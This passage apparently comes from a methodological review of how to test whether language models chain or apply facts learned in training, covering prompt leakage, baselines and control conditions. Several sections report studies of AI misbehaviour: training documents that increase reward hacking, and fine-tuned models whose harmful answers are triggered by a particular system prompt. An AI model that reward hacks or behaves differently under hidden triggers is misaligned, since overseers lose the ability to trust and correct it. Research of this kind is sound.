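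The experiments behind the perfect rank and the 20% accuracy measured different things. Feng and colleagues used one well-known relation, between a city and its language, and chose a learning rate at which chaining worked reliably. At some other rates, the model learned the facts equally well but could not chain them. Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B showed the same pattern more weakly. The OLMo result is close to a best case, while the 20% is an average over 63 types of question, some of them obscure.

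Feng and colleagues also ran an experiment directly relevant to chains of two invented facts. They randomly assigned an animal to each city and made up two relations, "dax" and "wug". If Tokyo's animal is the tiger, then "John Doe dax Tokyo" implies "John Doe wug the tiger". The model learned both statements for 80 people, then learned only the "dax" statement for 20 new people and had to complete the "wug" statement for them.

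No document stated that Tokyo goes with the tiger. The model had to learn this from the people in the training set and apply it to someone new. It succeeded when trained on the "dax" statements first or on both kinds mixed together, but did much worse when all the "wug" statements came first. Feng and colleagues argue that a model can learn to use a stored fact only if it has already learned the fact when it is trained on the consequence, and that otherwise it memorizes the consequence.

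They checked this by isolating what the "wug" stage had taught the model. They subtracted the model's parameters before that stage from its parameters afterwards, and added the difference to another copy that had learned different "dax" facts. The mean rank of the correct new conclusions improved from 9.13 to 1.13, which should not have happened if the difference contained only memorized answers. In a control, adding the difference from a model trained on the "wug" statements alone gave a mean rank of 8.38. The successful copy also gave some weight to the original conclusions, so the model had memorized part of what it saw.

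Models can therefore chain two invented associations under some conditions. The "dax" experiment differs from the test with Russ and Hay in at least two ways: the bridge entity is a real city, and each city's animal appears in training as the second step for several people.

### Why Russ, Hay and Showing might not connect

Balesni and colleagues suspect a mismatch between two ways of representing the bridge entity. The model learns to produce "Hay" as an output when trained on "Russ is married to Hay", and to use "Hay" as an input when trained on "Hay was born in Showing". Nothing in training requires the internal state that produces the name to also work as the input to a second lookup. With CoT, the model avoids this problem by writing "Hay" and then reading it.

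Shi's rerun of the semi-synthetic test supports this explanation. Shi added a loss term that pushed the model's state at a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart" towards the original model's state when it reads the country's name. Accuracy rose from 17% to 49%, against a ceiling of 67%, without any two-hop training. The two extra losses from the 2024 paper instead targeted the word to be produced and the input word. When Shi applied them to altered facts about real people and things, they did no better than ordinary fine-tuning.

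The wrong answers in that experiment also fit the explanation. After fine-tuning, between 25% and 56% of them were the bridge entity itself, such as "Japan" when the question asked for a head of state, which means the model had completed only the first step.

The mismatch does not by itself explain why real bridge entities work better. One reader of the forum post suggested that a model forms a usable concept only of things that appear in many contexts in its training data. Scala appears in thousands of documents, as the subject of some sentences and the object of others, while the only facts given about Hay, an invented spouse, are one marriage and one birthplace. Balesni and colleagues found this suggestion plausible but said they had no good explanation. Shi's method cannot test it, because the method relies on the model already having a way to read the bridge entity.

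*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) tests this more directly by adding training examples that map each bridge entity to itself, much as Ma and colleagues did for reversals. In synthetic experiments, this small addition let models chain facts they otherwise could not, which suggests that linking the input and output forms of a name can be enough.

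A different explanation is that models can use a fact in one step of two-hop reasoning only if they saw it used in that step during training. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, trained small models from scratch on questions about invented people, including a one-hop question for every fact. The models answered a new two-hop question only if its first fact had been the first step of another two-hop question in training, and its second fact the second step of another. The amount of information the models could store also suggested that they learned each fact twice, once for each position, though with CoT they seemed to need only one copy.

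This would account for the failure on the 243 test chains. Hay's birthplace never appeared as the second step of a question in training, and the 450 demonstrations could not provide that practice because each spouse belonged to only one chain. The "dax" experiment did provide it, since examples about other people had already linked Tokyo to the tiger.

The semi-synthetic results fit less well, as one of the researchers behind that study pointed out in the forum discussion. Pretraining may well have used the fact about Scala's creator as the second step of a chain, but the fact about Nadia's favourite language had appeared only on its own. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the findings. Its models, also trained from scratch, eventually completed some chains whose first fact they had seen only alone, provided the second fact had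 appeared in training as a second step. Otherwise they failed however long the training lasted.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues trace this to the upper layers. When a model answers a one-hop question, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only have to turn it into a word. A two-hop question requires the upper layers to perform a lookup, which they never learned to do from one-hop training. The researchers then trained only the upper layers on single facts, presented as internal states instead of words. This greatly improved performance on the failing cases, even though the training included no two-hop questions. Running the model's input through the same layers twice also worked, because the second lookup could then use the layers that had learned the fact.

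Even this weaker requirement cannot hold strictly for pretrained models. In Feng and colleagues' second-hop experiment, a model trained on "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe" only as a single fact could still use it as a second step. Pretraining on other facts may have already enabled the late layers to use a new one.

The remaining possibility is that the original test was too small or too unusual, since it used one pair of relations, names that are ordinary words, and only 450 demonstrated chains. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues found that models trained from scratch can learn to chain facts without CoT, but that the training data they need grows exponentially with the number of steps. Some obvious fixes have failed. Balesni and colleagues say that differences in learning rate, number of epochs and paraphrasing did not explain the gap between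 their two designs. They also recalled that teaching the facts before the demonstrations, an order supported by Feng and colleagues' results, did not help. The reader who repeated the same-document experiment also tried this and got the same result.

Other small experiments have been more successful. Zhang, Li and Wu's experiment with capitals and their animals also used invented bridge entities, yet training on plain statements was enough for 38.8% accuracy. Guessing was easier with only 20 countries than in the test with 243 chains, but it probably doesn't explain the whole score if all 20 animals were possible answers. In the forum discussion, another reader described a matching game with sets of items such as a country, a colour, a number and an animal. The model learns some of the links within each set and has to infer the rest. A set of six items has 30 directed links, and Pythia 70M,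 a very small language model, could learn the game from 12 of them. Gemma 3 1B could not, at least with a fine-tuning method that trains only a small number of added parameters. The reader gave no detailed results, but each item in the game takes part in several links, unlike in the marriage chains.

An experimenter could test these explanations separately with the lighthouses. Two keepers could share the Corrany lighthouse, with the training data including the two-hop question about only one of them. The lighthouse is still invented, but the model has now used its colour as a second step. If the model can then answer the question about the other keeper, the lack of practice was probably the main obstacle. If the model still fails, the experimenter could replace the lighthouse with a real one and give it an invented attribute, keeping everything else the same.

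Repeating the original test on newer models would also be useful. The strongest model that Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned on fully invented chains was GPT-4o, from 2024. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports that, without CoT, GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of two-hop questions about real facts and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%.

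## Answers given away by the prompt or test format

An experimenter can keep the conclusion out of every training document and still give it away in the test. The prompt may repeat a phrase that appeared next to the answer in training, or the wrong options may be easy to rule out. An unfamiliar prompt format can also cause the opposite error, by failing to bring out something the model has learned. In the chatbot experiments, the researchers asked the same models the same questions in seven formats, which shows how large these effects can be.

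### One model, seven prompts

Berglund and colleagues made this comparison on the GPT-3 models they had trained with both rewordings and demonstrations. All the demonstrations used one format, in which the chatbot writes down a thought (for example, that it is Oryx and so must respond in French) and then replies. The other six formats did not appear in training. The scores are averages over the seven tested chatbots.

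| Format of the test prompt | Largest GPT-3 | Next largest |
|---|---|---|
| Training format, with room for a thought | 42% | 20% |
| Plain: a sentence stating the input, then the chatbot's name | 37% | 29% |
| A question about how the chatbot would respond | 34% | 19% |
| Plain: the input with a label, then the chatbot's name | 29% | 16% |
| Python code that calls the chatbot | 19% | 7% |
| The question format after a worked example | 8% | 3% |
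| The Python format after a worked example | 5% | 1% |

The largest model's score ranges from 5% to 42% depending on the format, with no change to its parameters. Someone who had tried only the format that scored 5% would have concluded that the model could barely reason out of context. The 42% could overstate this ability, because the format was familiar and let the model reason in writing. But these aids probably explain little of the score, since a plain format did almost as well with the largest model and better with the next largest.

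The prompt mattered even more in the two-document version, which called Pangolin "Latent's AI assistant" or a similar alias. Most scores were close to zero, except on the German task with the labelled plain format, where GPT-3 models usually replied in German. Without the German task, only two formats scored above zero, and one of them did so only with the largest model.

With the other plain format, the largest model never replied in German, even in the easier version that named Pangolin. The best evidence that GPT-3 combined two documents therefore depends on one task with one prompt wording. Hundreds of training documents mentioned German, so the model might reply in German for any company's assistant. Giving it the same questions addressed to other companies' assistants would test this.

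### Wording repeated from training

A test prompt usually has to share a name with the training documents, but any other shared word could give away the answer. Suppose one document describes Corrany's green tower as "storm-battered", and the test asks for the colour of the storm-battered lighthouse that Ilse Varnhold keeps. The model can get from "storm-battered" to "green" without knowing which lighthouse she keeps. The experimenter can check for this by replacing her name with that of a white lighthouse's keeper, without changing the rest of the question. If the model still answers "green", it is relying on the adjective.

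The aliases in the chatbot study removed even the shared name. Scores fell, but the aliases also added a step, so the drop does not measure how much the name had helped.

Reusing a whole training sentence in the prompt is a stronger cue. Gao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Writability and the Pathway*, attached new memory tables to GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and trained them on 50 invented sentences such as "Altherion was founded in the year 1380". The model completed all 50 correctly when given each sentence without its last word. When asked ordinary questions instead, it included the right words in 5.3% to 28.7% of replies, depending on which parts the researchers had trained and how, and no reply matched the expected answer exactly.

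The perfect score shows that the model had memorized 50 sentences, but not that it knew 50 facts. The low scores are harder to interpret, because the question did not ask for a short answer and GPT-2 may have failed only because of the format. Gao and colleagues also tested both kinds of prompt with 50 names the model had never trained on, which is a good check whenever a template is reused. If the model completes "was founded in the year" with the expected year as often for untrained names as for trained ones, it is guessing from the template.

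In their two-hop experiments, Balesni and colleagues tested one-hop recall with the same questions they had used in training, so the near-perfect one-hop scores could partly reflect memorized replies. The CoT results on two-hop questions are better evidence that the models had learned the facts, because the models had not trained on those questions.

Jan, Ali and colleagues (2025) went further to avoid repeated wording in *Data Doping or True Intelligence?*. They fine-tuned five models on questions and answers about 126 facts from 2024, then rewrote each question so that it shared no words with the original except essential names. The models correctly answered 45% to 61% of the rewritten questions, and 21% to 30% of broader questions that required applying the fact. The broader questions were also harder, so the two sets differed in more than wording.

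A question can resemble the training data in form even when they share no words. When Jan and colleagues taught the same facts through translation exercises, the models correctly answered only 12% to 22% of the rewritten questions. They suggest that answering questions makes a model process the content more deeply than translating does. But the test also consisted of questions, which favours models trained to answer them. A fairer comparison would test both sets of models on both question answering and translation.

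System prompts, the standing instructions that come before a user's question, can also contain cues. If every training question about the keepers came with "You are a guide to the Corrany coast", repeating that line in the test would name the bridge entity. Even a neutral system prompt can affect the results if the model has learned to use the facts only when that prompt is present. The experimenter can test for this by asking each question with the training system prompt, with a different one and with none.

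The effect can be very large. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% harmless chat. Training on insecure code alone can lead such models to give harmful or dishonest answers to unrelated questions. After training on the mixture, they gave such answers less than 0.4% and 2.1% of the time without a system prompt, but 25.0% and 43.3% of the time with a system prompt that asked for the answer inside a code template, as in a programming task. The experiment measured behaviour rather than recall of facts, so the effect on recall may differ in size.

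### Worked examples and lists of answers

Experimenters often put a few worked examples in the prompt to show the kind of answer they want. These examples can give away the answer if one of them contains the tested fact, or if their answers form a pattern. After three examples that all end in "green", a model may output "green" again. Experimenters can detect this by changing the answers in the examples while keeping the question the same.

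Examples in the prompt can also lower scores. In the chatbot study, Berglund and colleagues added an example of an auxiliary chatbot at work to hint that the model should act on the descriptions, but this cut the largest model's score from 34% to 8% in one format and from 19% to 5% in the other. They do not explain the drop, but the model may have imitated the example's task instead of recalling the right one. The Python format may have had a similar problem even without the added example, since it always included a line in which another assistant correctly adds 83 and 11.

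Listing the possible answers helps the model in a different way, because it only has to find the right answer more plausible than the others, not produce it. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) measured how much this depends on the wrong options in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*. They took a small model trained on English, continued its training on Persian text that never mentioned the subjects of 500 test facts, and tested whether it could use its English knowledge in Persian. Each question had one right answer and four wrong ones. The model scored 42.4% when the wrong answers were drawn at random from the same category, but 32.4% when they were chosen to be close to the right one, such as other cities in the same region.

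Guessing would give 20%, but the original model, with no training on Persian, already scored 31.4% with the random options and 26.0% with the hard ones. The gains over that model were 11.0 and 6.4 points.

The answer options also changed which facts seemed to carry over better. Among facts the model knew in English, it did better on Persian-related subjects than on general ones when the options were random (55.2% against 48.7%), but much worse when they were hard (25.0% against 41.5%). A Persian name suggests an Iranian city, which gives away the answer only if the other options are cities outside Iran. The 25.0% figure is rough because it comes from only about 24 facts.

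A simple check is to show the model the answer options without the question. If it picks the right one more often than chance, the options contain clues to the answer. Multiple-choice tests can also miss knowledge, as they did for the reversal-curse facts that models could state in open-ended answers but not pick from a list.

Restricted decoding is a less visible way of supplying the options. The prompt contains no list, but the software blocks any token that could not continue a valid answer. In the lighthouse test, a model that would have replied "tall" has to name one of the five colours instead, and will be right about a fifth of the time by chance.

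*Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (El Hamdani, Haffoudhi et al., 2025) applied this method to questions about real facts. The method raised Llama-3.1-70B's F1 score, which penalizes both wrong and missing answers, from 32.3% to 46.0%. The paper concludes that ordinary scoring underestimates what models know, and some of its examples support this. When asked what the Washington Square Arch is made of, a model answered "marble", which did not match the expected "Tuckahoe marble". With restricted decoding, it gave the full name. But the restriction may have supplied the word "Tuckahoe" if the list of allowed answers contained few other kinds of marble.

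El Hamdani and colleagues also calculated the score from always giving the most common answer to each type of question, which shows how well a model could do by guessing alone. For invented facts, the experimenter can apply the same restriction to the model before fine-tuning.

Balesni and colleagues combined several of these aids in their test on fully invented facts. They repeated the training system prompts, put 20 worked examples in the prompt and restricted the two open models to answers from the test set. The models still scored at chance without CoT, so leakage cannot have distorted the main result. However, the chatbot study shows that worked examples do not always help.

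### Room to write out reasoning

If a model writes "Pangolin speaks German, so I should answer in German" before its reply, it is reasoning in context, at least for the last step. A model told to answer immediately, as in Evans's Taylor Swift example, may not comply. Restricted decoding prevents written reasoning because the model can write only an answer. When Balesni and colleagues could not restrict decoding, they rejected any correct reply that also contained the bridge entity. Released models whose reasoning is hidden from the user need other safeguards.

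The chatbots' replies were free text, so Berglund and colleagues could not block written reasoning. They read ten replies per task for each prompt not meant to invite it, and found no reasoning before the answer in any of them. With no cases in ten, the true rate for any one task could plausibly be as high as 26%, by the calculation used earlier for the reversal curse. Pooling all seven tasks gives 70 replies and lowers that limit to about 4%, but only if the rate is the same for every task.

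Reading a random sample of replies is also a poor way to find the reasoning behind correct answers. Suppose a model answers 10% of questions correctly, and recites the description first in those replies only. A random sample of ten replies would have about a 35% chance ($0.9^{10}$) of containing no recitation. Reading only the correct replies, about ten in a set of 100, would reveal the recitation.

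The scoring would not have detected recitation. For Aardvark, a reply counted as correct if the calling code appeared anywhere in it, even after recited text. The grading instructions for Albatross include a sample reply that states the chatbot's task instead of doing it. If a model wrote that sample, recitation did sometimes happen.

The comparison of formats is more reassuring than the ten samples. Berglund and colleagues found that the two formats that sometimes led to written reasoning did not score significantly higher than the plain formats. If written reasoning helped so little when the prompt invited it, occasional unprompted reasoning is unlikely to explain the plain formats' scores.

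### Prompts that hide what a model knows

A low score in an unfamiliar format may be weak evidence of what the model learned. In an extreme case from *Augur* (2026), a fine-tuned Qwen3-32B model had to choose one of five verdicts on proposed product and policy changes. It scored 73% with its usual prompt and 0% with a generic one. With the generic prompt, models invented verdicts outside the five, such as "rollback", so the zero reflects a failure to use the right labels. The test had only 11 cases, but fine-tuning had made this model more sensitive to the prompt than the base model was.

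Knowledge tests often use a different format from the training data. In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro on 259 Wikipedia articles about events in 2024. The model then answered 11% of exam-style questions correctly. This score alone doesn't show whether the model learned little or learned the articles but could not use them to answer questions. Nearly 4,000 further runs varied the training and test formats, among other things. Question-answer pairs were among the most effective training formats, and encyclopedia-style articles were among the least effective.

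Researchers can check whether the prompt is at fault by adding the missing fact to it and leaving everything else unchanged. If the model still fails, it does not understand what the prompt is asking for. Berglund and colleagues tested their chatbot tasks with the descriptions in the prompt, and the models did better, but these prompts used a different format with added examples. The comparison therefore shows that the models could do many of the tasks, but not whether they understood each of the seven formats.

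Another check is to use the same wording to test something the model has certainly learned. In the chatbot study, this could be the task of an auxiliary chatbot, which the model saw 50 times. If the model cannot act as that chatbot in the Python format, its failure to act as Pangolin in that format is only weak evidence that it cannot reason out of context.

### Choosing the wordings in advance

Any single wording can give away the answer or obscure it, so an experimenter should use several and choose them before seeing any results. Berglund and colleagues wrote most of their formats without tuning them, but they refined the question format by trying versions on test questions and keeping the best. They also made the 37% format their default partly because it scored higher than the other plain format. Choosing the highest-scoring wording after seeing the scores tends to overstate the result,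 even when both wordings are reasonable.

For the lighthouse test, the experimenter could write six wordings before training starts: two direct questions, two sentences to complete and two in unrelated formats, such as a line in a table. The experimenter would then search the training documents for any phrases they share with the wordings, apart from the necessary names. Any wordings used to choose training settings should be excluded from the final score. The experimenter would give the rest to both the trained model and the control model, and report every wording's score on each task, along with the average and the range.

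Some recent work already does part of this. Oji and colleagues wrote five sentence templates for each type of fact, averaged each candidate answer's score across them, and reported that accuracy varied by at most 5.2 points between templates. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) gives separate results for three wordings of each system prompt, with 100 responses per wording. The effect varied in strength but appeared with all three wordings, and it never appeared in models without the relevant fine-tuning.

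In the chatbot study, three formats were absent from training, had no added example and were not tuned on test questions. The largest model averaged 28% on them, with a range of 19% to 37%. This average is below the 37% from the default format and is a better estimate of how the model would do with an untried wording.

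## Baselines and control conditions

GPT-3 averaged 28% on untried wordings of the chatbot test, up from 2% before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes a model in several ways at once, so this comparison cannot show whether the gain came from learning what Pangolin does or from another change, such as learning to give short answers. Other comparisons can separate these effects, though each leaves some questions unanswered.

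| Comparison | Explanation it can exclude | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The untrained model | The model already knew or could guess the answer | General effects of fine-tuning, such as answering instead of refusing |
| A model trained without the key documents | General effects of fine-tuning on similar text | An effect of the documents' vocabulary, not of what they state |
| Facts re-paired at random | A habit of giving certain answers | Association between things that occurred together |
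| A matched conclusion that does not follow | Association between things that occurred together | A conclusion memorized from training |
| Partial questions that omit a needed fact | A guess from part of the question | A memorized answer to the whole question |
| One-hop recall | Missing facts | Facts stored in a form the model cannot use |
| The same task with the facts in the prompt | A task the model cannot do, or a prompt it misunderstands | Facts it never learned or cannot retrieve |
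| The same question with CoT | Missing facts, or an inability to combine them even in writing | The reason it fails without writing |

The first five comparisons help to interpret a right answer, and the last three a wrong one.

### Untrained models and shuffled prompts

Testing the untrained model shows whether the invented facts can be guessed without training, but this baseline can be too easy to beat. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues note that untrained models often refuse to answer questions about an unknown function, which makes their scores artificially low. A fine-tuned model that always answered "x + 14" would beat those scores without having learned which function was which.

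For most of their tests, they therefore used a harder baseline. They had trained GPT-3.5 on the inputs and outputs of 19 functions, each named with a random string of letters. For each correct definition, they measured how often the model gave it when the prompt asked about a randomly chosen function. If $q_j$ is the question about function $j$ and $a_i$ is the right answer for function $i$, the baseline averages over all $n^2$ combinations:

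$$b=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}P(a_i\mid q_j)\le\frac{1}{n}.$$

A model that has not learned which name belongs to which function or city can average at most 5.3% across 19 functions and 20% across the five hidden cities in the location task, because the probabilities it gives to different answers to one question cannot add up to more than 1. The models named the right city 56% of the time, so they had learned which name belonged to which city. When they had to apply two functions one after the other, they beat the baseline by only 6%.

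Shuffling the prompts takes no extra training, but it misses clues in the names, such as keepers' names that suggest their nationality. Training a second model on different facts is a stricter control. In their coin task, Treutlein and colleagues trained some models on flips of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time and others on flips of an 80% coin. The models were not very accurate at stating the bias, so an experimenter who looked only at absolute accuracy could easily have missed what they had learned. But models trained on the 80% coin consistently gave "0.8" a higher probability than models trained on the 70% coin did, and this difference was enough to identify the right coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. Telling the two coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so the models must have combined evidence from many documents.

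### The reward experiment

Berglund and colleagues used a control model trained without the key documents to test whether a description could help a model find a hidden reward. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on descriptions of ten invented chatbots, each reworded 300 times, and on 50 demonstrations for each of two of the chatbots. For the control, they removed the descriptions of one chatbot, Pangolin, which were less than 10% of the data. Neither model saw an example of Pangolin replying in German.

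Both models then went through reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce outputs that earn a higher score, or reward. The prompts, all in English, asked how Pangolin would respond to a request for a one-sentence film review. The reward for a reply $y$ was

$$R(y)=\text{sentiment}(y)+10\cdot\text{german}(y).$$

The first term measures how positive the review is, from 0 to 1. The second is 1 if the reply is in German and 0 otherwise. A model that writes glowing reviews in English can therefore earn at most 1, and it can encounter the larger reward only if it happens to answer in German.

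The control model never found the reward for replying in German, and its reward levelled off at about 0.95. The model trained on descriptions of Pangolin reached 9.16. After 500 training steps it was replying in German 88% of the time, which accounts for 8.8 of that reward. Each figure is an average over 50 runs. The control performed much like ten further runs that started from LLaMA-7B without the first stage of fine-tuning. Training on the other nine chatbots therefore didn't help the model find the reward, so the difference must come from the descriptions of Pangolin.

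The size of the gap is weak evidence of how well the model had learned to act on the description, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a reward and can make a rare German reply common. In the ordinary chatbot test, LLaMA-7B replied as Pangolin in German only 9% of the time. The 50 runs came from only five fine-tuned models, each used ten times, but that hardly matters with a gap this large.

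Deleting the descriptions of Pangolin also removed most of the control's training text about German. The model trained on those descriptions might have become slightly more likely to write German under any name, which would have been enough for it to receive the reward by chance. Berglund and colleagues checked two other chatbots after the reinforcement learning and found that their use of German had risen far less than Pangolin's. But every prompt during that stage named Pangolin, so the training would have linked German to that name even if the initial increase had been general. A better control would swap two descriptions, so that Pangolin speaks Spanish and another chatbot speaks German. German would then appear equally often in both models' training text.

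### Identifying a chatbot from its behaviour

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, reversed the chatbot task by asking models to name a chatbot from examples of its behavior. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers about each of three chatbots: Pangolin, Albatross (which answers yes-or-no questions incorrectly) and Axolotl (which uses words that begin with vowels). They then showed the models a conversation in which the assistant behaved like one of the three, and asked the assistant for its name.

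The control models were not fine-tuned on the descriptions and never gave the right name. This is weak evidence, because nothing in their training described the invented chatbots. The fine-tuned model with no examples in its prompt was a more useful baseline. In that condition, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin 49% of the time, and this rose to at least 84% after one or more German replies. The examples therefore added about 35 percentage points, whereas a comparison with the control would suggest 84. Neither of the other chatbots gave a positive result, and GPT-4o called itself Axolotl less often after seeing examples of Axolotl's style than before. GPT-4o mini did not succeed with any of the three.

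A second experiment had a mixed result. Imran and colleagues trained the models in seven rounds on replies with a growing share of words that begin with vowels. After four rounds, half the words in the fine-tuned GPT-4o's replies began with vowels, while the control took seven rounds to reach that level. If GPT-4o had inferred that it was being trained to act as Axolotl, it should also have used that name increasingly often. It did so for two rounds, but by the sixth it used the name less than it had before the first. It may have forgotten the earlier training.

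The control also skipped the first stage, so the faster learning might come from extra fine-tuning of any kind. A control trained on the descriptions of Pangolin and Albatross, but not Axolotl, would have tested this.

### Conclusions that do not follow

A model can pass all of these comparisons by learning which things occur together. To find out how easily this happens, Huang and colleagues divided 100 invented people among five cities. The training text gave everyone's city but the language of only four of the 20 people in each city. Five models then had to predict the languages of the other 80 people.

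In one version, Huang and colleagues used pairs that matched reality, so people in Paris spoke French. In another, they scrambled the pairs, so people in Paris spoke Mandarin. Three more versions paired things with no real connection, such as a person's country of birth and the programming language they use. The score is the mean rank of the expected answer among ten candidates (five cities and five languages, for example), where 0 is perfect. A model that had learned only to answer with a language would average 2.

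| Model | City and language, real | City and language, scrambled | Country and programming language | Profession and disliked colour | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

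Seventeen of the 20 scores for scrambled or unconnected pairs are below 2 (lower is better), and half are below 1. Four examples were often enough for a model to predict that someone born in Brazil writes code in Assembly. But every model did best on the real pairs, and Qwen-2's 4.55 on the scrambled pairs is no better than putting all ten candidates in random order. Huang and colleagues think the real pairs are easier because they agree with what the models learned in pretraining. They chose the learning rate that gave the best test score for each model and type of pair, so the table shows the models' performance under favourable conditions.

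A larger test used 500 real people and paired ten birthplaces with ten sports at random. This time the training text gave the sport for half the people. The correct sport's mean rank ranged from 0.68 to 3.30, compared with 4.5 for ranking the ten sports at random. Llama-3's results varied too much across seeds to be informative.

Huang and colleagues also explain mathematically why so few examples are enough. They study a one-layer model in which two matrices, called the value and output matrices, turn the input into scores for the possible answers. Let $h$ be the right answer's score minus a wrong answer's score, scaled so that it is at least 1 for everything in the training data. For a person whose language the model has not seen, they prove that, under certain conditions,

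$$h\ge\min\left\{\sqrt{\frac{m_{\text{train}}}{m_{\text{test}}}},\,1\right\},$$

where $m_{\text{train}}$ and $m_{\text{test}}$ are the numbers of people per city whose language the training text gives and leaves out. With four and 16 people, the bound is 0.5. It is above zero even with a single example, and it does not depend on whether the city has any real connection with the language.

The result depends on training the two matrices separately, because gradient descent then favours a simple pattern that all the people in a city share. If a single matrix replaces their product, the model can represent the same answers, but training leaves the entries for unseen combinations at zero. $h$ is then zero when the wrong answer is another language, so the model can only guess which language is right. The proof covers a model with one layer and no pretraining, so it cannot explain why real pairs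 are easier for the larger models.

In this design, a model could conclude that Raul speaks French because he lives in Paris without using what it knows about France, by copying the pattern from four other people in Paris. The scrambled version measures how well copying works, so better performance on the real pairs is stronger evidence that the model used prior knowledge.

Huang and colleagues call the unsupported conclusions hallucinations, which is debatable. If the model has seen what language four people in Paris speak, and all four speak Mandarin, expecting a fifth to speak it too is ordinary induction. Feng and colleagues' "dax" and "wug" experiment had much the same structure, and they counted the same kind of generalization as a success. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but an experimenter who wants to claim that a model chained two facts still has to rule out this simpler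 kind of induction.

A model may transfer a fact from one person to another because the training data link the two people, even when the fact doesn't follow. Suppose the training documents state that one keeper works at the Corrany lighthouse, that her lighthouse is green, and that she plays the cello. The only fact they give about a second keeper is that he works at the same lighthouse. It follows that his lighthouse is green, but not that he plays the cello. If the model predicts "cello" for him as often as "green", the link between the keepers is enough to explain both answers. For a fair comparison, the two facts need to appear in equal numbers of documents, and their answers need to be equally easy to guess.

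The experimenter could also break the association in the training data. Mai and Kaczér (2026) did this in *ContextLift* for models that had learned to misbehave only in contexts resembling their harmful training examples. They copied half of the harmless examples, added a sentence of context from a random training prompt to each copy, and left the harmless answer unchanged. Here, the experimenter could similarly add other pairs of keepers who share a lighthouse but play different instruments.

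### The same words with a different claim

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tried to hold the vocabulary constant while changing what the documents claimed about reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. One set of documents described Anthropic's model Claude as prone to it, and the other described Claude as never doing it. Neither set contained examples of reward hacking, and both used the related keywords about equally often.

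In the largest model, the first set raised reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, and the second lowered it to 3.5%. Exposure to the vocabulary alone should not move the rate in opposite directions. But one of the smaller models showed no increase, and another showed no decrease. The models could also write out their reasoning first, so the experiment did not test reasoning without chain of thought.

The second set also served as a control for measuring how often the model's written reasoning aimed at maximizing reward. This rose from 0.5% to 7.3% after training on the first set, but also rose to 2.2% after training on the second. The effect of the first set is therefore 6.8 percentage points compared with the model before this training, and 5.1 compared with the model trained on the opposite claim. Hu and colleagues suspect that the second set had some effect because a few of its documents recommend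 following the user's intentions as the best way to maximize reward.

The control documents should state a different fact rather than deny the original one. In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) trained models on documents labeled as fictional at the beginning and end. The models identified the claims as fictional only about 9% of the time. A control model trained on "It is false that the Corrany lighthouse is green" might likewise answer "green", which would make the control look like the treatment. Training the control model on "The Corrany lighthouse is white" avoids this.

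*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) also compared two models trained on contrasting data. Terry fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B to name favourite sports teams, using about 100 examples from the American South for one model and about 100 from coastal states for the other. Terry predicted that the southern model would become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal, but the comparison contradicted this. Terry had fixed the nine political questions, each with an answer from 0 to 9, before testing the models.

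Both fine-tuned models changed a lot, but in much the same way. The original model almost always rated its support for gay marriage 9, while both fine-tuned models occasionally rated theirs 1. Both also became more supportive of the right to bear arms. If Terry had trained only the southern model, these answers would have looked like evidence that it had inferred conservative views from a taste in sports. But the coastal model gave them too, so the region of the teams cannot explain them.

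The cause of the change is unclear because there was no neutral fine-tuning condition. Terry suggests that the models may have learned to express opinions in general, since the original model usually denies having any. They may also have become less coherent, as some of their explanations contradicted their ratings or made no sense. A third model trained to name a favourite colour could help show whether sport contributed to the change.

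### Leaving facts out and putting them in

Partial questions test whether a model needs the whole question to answer correctly. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) treats a question as open to a shortcut if a model can answer it correctly from only part of its text. For the lighthouse test, one partial question would omit Ilse Varnhold's name, and another would include her name but omit that she keeps a lighthouse.

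Filters for real-world questions usually drop every item that a model answers correctly from a partial version. This can distort a test with only five possible answers. If a model answers "green" whenever it is unsure, the filter removes every question about a green lighthouse, and the model will score zero on the rest instead of 20% if it keeps guessing "green". With invented facts, keeping all the questions and comparing scores on the full and partial versions is simpler.

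One control puts the facts in the prompt instead of the training data. If the model still fails, its failure after fine-tuning on those facts is hard to interpret. Berglund and colleagues found that smaller models were worse at the chatbot tasks even with the description in the prompt, so part of the improvement with size came from being better at the tasks themselves. But the control does not set an upper limit on what fine-tuning can achieve, since GPT-3.5 did better on Treutlein and colleagues' tasks after fine-tuning than with the training documents in its prompt.

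### A minimum set for each kind of test

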